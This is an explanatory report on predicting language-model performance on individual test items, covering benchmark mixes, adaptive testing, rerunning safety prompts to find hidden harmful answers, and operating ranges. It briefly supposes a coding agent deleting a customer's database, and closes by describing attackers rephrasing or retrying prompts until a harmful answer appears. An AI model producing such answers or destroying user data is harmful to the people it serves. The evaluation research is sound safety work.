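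Curves also explain how two sound benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Suppose model A is more reliable on easy questions and model B is better on hard ones. (The figures are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy questions | 95% | 85% |
| Success on hard questions | 30% | 50% |
| Score on a benchmark with 80% easy questions | 82% | 78% |
| Score on a benchmark with 40% easy questions | 56% | 64% |

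Model A scores higher on one benchmark and model B on the other. This can happen only if the models' curves cross, because if A were better at both levels of difficulty, it would score higher on any mix of the two.

The mix of difficulties in a test can also make the same models look capable or incapable. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that the ADeLe researchers used this to explain the dispute over whether AI can reason. They found that some reasoning tests need only basic problem-solving, while others need advanced logic and specialist knowledge, so both sides had evidence for their claims.

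### Testing with fewer questions

Evaluators can save a lot of money by leaving out questions whose results they could have predicted. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on this idea. On several well-known benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions are enough to estimate the full score closely. Some methods use the text of the questions to choose a varied subset, and others use earlier models' answers to find the most informative questions. Adaptive methods choose each question based on the model's answers so far.

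How much testing an evaluator can skip depends on what they want to know. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks, aiming to reproduce each benchmark's ranking of models with a rank correlation above 0.90. Where this was possible, they reduced the testing by at least 80%. On AIR-Bench 2024 they reduced it by 99.9%, equivalent to using about six of its 5,694 prompts. Six prompts may be enough to rank a varied group of models, but an evaluator can't tell from them which of the other prompts will produce a harmful answer.

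Even rankings can be wrong when models are close. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026), Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues stop testing clearly different models early and use the remaining tests on those that are close. Ling and colleagues warn that ranking close models may require almost the full benchmark. They conclude that no reduction in benchmark size is safe in every case, and that simple random sampling can compete with more elaborate methods, particularly when new models are much stronger than those used to choose the questions.

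Another problem, raised in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), is that most adaptive methods need a bank of questions with known difficulties, which a new or safety-critical test may not have. The paper instead proposes analysing results as they arrive and stopping once there is enough evidence.

Developers can also skip whole benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), hid half of each model's known benchmark scores and predicted them from the other half. For 74 of 84 models, the median error was below 15% of the true score. This method can give a developer a rough idea of a new model's strengths, but it predicts only average scores, not which questions the model will get wrong.

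### Finding failures that a few runs miss

Most benchmarks run each prompt only a few times. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 2% of the time, five runs will show no failure 90% of the time (0.98⁵), while 150 runs will show none only 5% of the time. Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so an evaluator would like to know which of the apparently safe prompts to run again.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied this problem with the AIR-Bench prompts and two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They ran each prompt five times and trained a classifier on the results, using the wording of the prompts and a numerical representation of their meaning. They then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed, scoring each with a classifier that had not been trained on any prompt from the same intent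 group. They used 150 separate runs per prompt to find which of these could fail.

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers in 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Failure share in the riskiest tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |
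| Hidden failures found by rerunning that tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate of unsafe answers, but they missed about half of the Qwen prompts that could produce one. Rerunning the tenth of prompts that a trained classifier ranked riskiest found 201 of the 790 missed Qwen prompts, 2.54 times the roughly 79 expected from a random tenth. Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five closest prompts that had already failed did almost as well for Qwen without a trained classifier, finding 2.40 times as many as random selection.

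A language model graded the answers, and it agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200. With 150 runs per prompt, if the grader wrongly marked one safe answer in a thousand as a failure, about 14% of completely safe prompts would appear to fail at least once. The lower figure for Gemma suggests that such mistakes are usually rarer than that, but some of the hidden failures may still be grading errors.

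Broadwater and Broadwater stress that finding failures efficiently does not certify a model as safe. About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the riskiest tenth. They also tested the ranking only within the same benchmark, so it might work less well on real users' prompts.

A tester who concentrates on risky problems will see more failures than an ordinary user would. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting the results. Suppose a certain number appears in 5% of ordinary problems, and the tester puts it in 50% of the test problems. Each failure with that number counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of a failure, and every other failure counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of tests gives an unbiased estimate of the ordinary failure rate.

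Kim and colleagues' method is meant for very reliable models. If a model fails once in 100,000 problems, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around ten million random tests. They used templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers. Their program starts with random values, records which ones appear in failures, and uses those values more often in the next round.

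On some templates, a single value accounted for more than 80% of the failures. On a juggling problem, gpt-oss-20b failed mainly when two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In one case it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Few evaluators would have listed 2/7 as a feature in advance, and none of the five views of failure obviously predicts these errors.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling for the same precision. On every other combination of model and template, the saving was 17-fold or less, and often under twofold. The 156-fold saving depended on counting a failure only when the most common of 16 answers was wrong. With four answers instead of 16, the saving on the same template almost disappeared. Taking the most common answer leaves mainly the errors that the model repeats, which are easier to find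 by searching the inputs. If failures are spread widely over the inputs, there is no region in which to concentrate the tests.

### Benchmarks that score predictability

Some newer benchmarks reward predictable performance as well as accuracy. Two tests with the same average score can differ a lot in how predictable performance is. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and the other about judging logical arguments. A group of models averaged about 83% on both. On the table task, results varied more from question to question but were more consistent when a model repeated the same question. A good predictor could therefore identify more of the failures on that task.

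*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) scores a language model together with an assessor that predicts each result without seeing the model's answer. It scores them together because an assessor could perfectly predict a model that always fails. PredictaBoard removes the questions with the highest predicted risk of failure until the failure rate on the rest falls to an acceptable level. The share of questions left is the *predictably valid region*. For Charton's inversion model and the cut at 62, this region would include at least 89% of matrices at an acceptable failure rate of 5%.

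The first results for language models were much weaker. Pacchiardi and colleagues combined 41 models with 12 simple assessors that read the question text. Most assessors were about as good as chance at ranking questions, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The most accurate model answered 75% of the questions correctly, so it was fairly easy to find a large region with 80% accuracy. The regions were much smaller at 90% and almost vanished above 95%. They also shrank when the assessors predicted results on a different benchmark.

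These figures are a low starting point for later work, since the assessors were basic and the strongest models were versions of GPT-4o. But they may be too favourable in one respect, because PredictaBoard uses the test results to decide how many questions to remove. Someone using an assessor in practice would have to set the threshold beforehand and might see a higher failure rate.

*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, run by the AIMS lab at Stanford, tests how many graded answers a program needs to predict an AI system's performance. Programs forecast whether the system will answer each question on a hidden benchmark correctly, after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of its graded answers. The score is a weighted average of the Brier scores at these six stages, with half the weight on forecasts made after three answers or fewer. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting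 50% scores 0.25.

*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) describes an entry that prompts Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate how accurate the named system will be. The entry moves this estimate towards 50% and gives it the weight of four graded answers. If Claude's estimate is 80%, the starting forecast is 72.5%. If the system then gets four of its first seven questions right, the forecast becomes (4 + 4 × 0.725)/(7 + 4) ≈ 63%. In trial runs on 39 combinations of system and benchmark, the starting forecasts had a Brier score of 0.199.

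Ergun, Wang and colleagues, in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), used a simpler starting point based on public results and gave it the weight of only two answers. Their entry scored 0.188 over all six stages. The 0.199 score covers only the forecasts made before any answers, so the two are not directly comparable.

A forecaster can score well in this competition without predicting which questions a system will get wrong. If a system is right 75% of the time, forecasting 75% for every question gives a Brier score of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Shan and colleagues found that their approach works mainly this way. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions. But on benchmarks released after Claude's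 training data ended, its estimates ranked systems only slightly better than the systems' release dates did.

### Operating ranges and safety claims

An *operating range* is a set of conditions under which a system is known to work well enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate its value with two self-driving systems. One always detects pedestrians in daylight but often misses them at night. The other is better on average, but its failures follow no pattern. They argue that the first is safer because a human can take over at night.

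The inversion results would support the claim that, for matrices drawn in the same way as the test matrices and with condition numbers below 62, the model fails 1.3% of the time. This is more informative than an average of 89%, because a user can check whether a particular matrix has a condition number below 62.

Few evaluators or AI companies seem to have used predictions about individual instances in this way in 2025 or 2026. METR's time horizons are probably the closest example in regular use. Besides the 50% horizon, METR (2026) uses the slope of the fitted curve to calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. But METR aims to measure capabilities, not to decide which tasks are safe to give a model.

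The curve also shows how much a model's operating range shrinks when failures are serious enough to require higher reliability. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 10 hours and 80% of the time on 2-hour tasks. On a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 3 minutes. That figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which may not hold for short tasks, so an evaluator would need to test many short tasks before claiming 99% reliability.

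Rare failures are hard to rule out even within a well-tested range. Kim and colleagues calculate that if a model has no failures in a million random tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about five in a million, at 99% confidence. They also note that GPT-5.2 avoided violations in 99.944% of OpenAI's internal safety tests, which would mean more than 500 violations per million queries. Ordinary queries are probably less risky than safety-test queries, but a widely used model answers far more than a million of them.

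A failure rate also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. A coding agent that fails on 1% of tasks might leave only small bugs in those tasks, or it might delete a customer's database in one of them. A predictor of only whether the agent fails doesn't distinguish these cases. An evaluator could fit a separate predictor for severe failures, but would usually have very few examples to fit it to.

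Deliberate attacks are the hardest case, because an attacker chooses the instances. Someone who wants a harmful answer can rephrase a request until every measured feature looks safe, or keep trying the same one. If a prompt makes the model fail 2% of the time, 150 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also use an assessor to find a model's weak points, but expect defenders to benefit more. A safety claim based on an operating range therefore needs separate evidence from testers who are trying to make the system fail.
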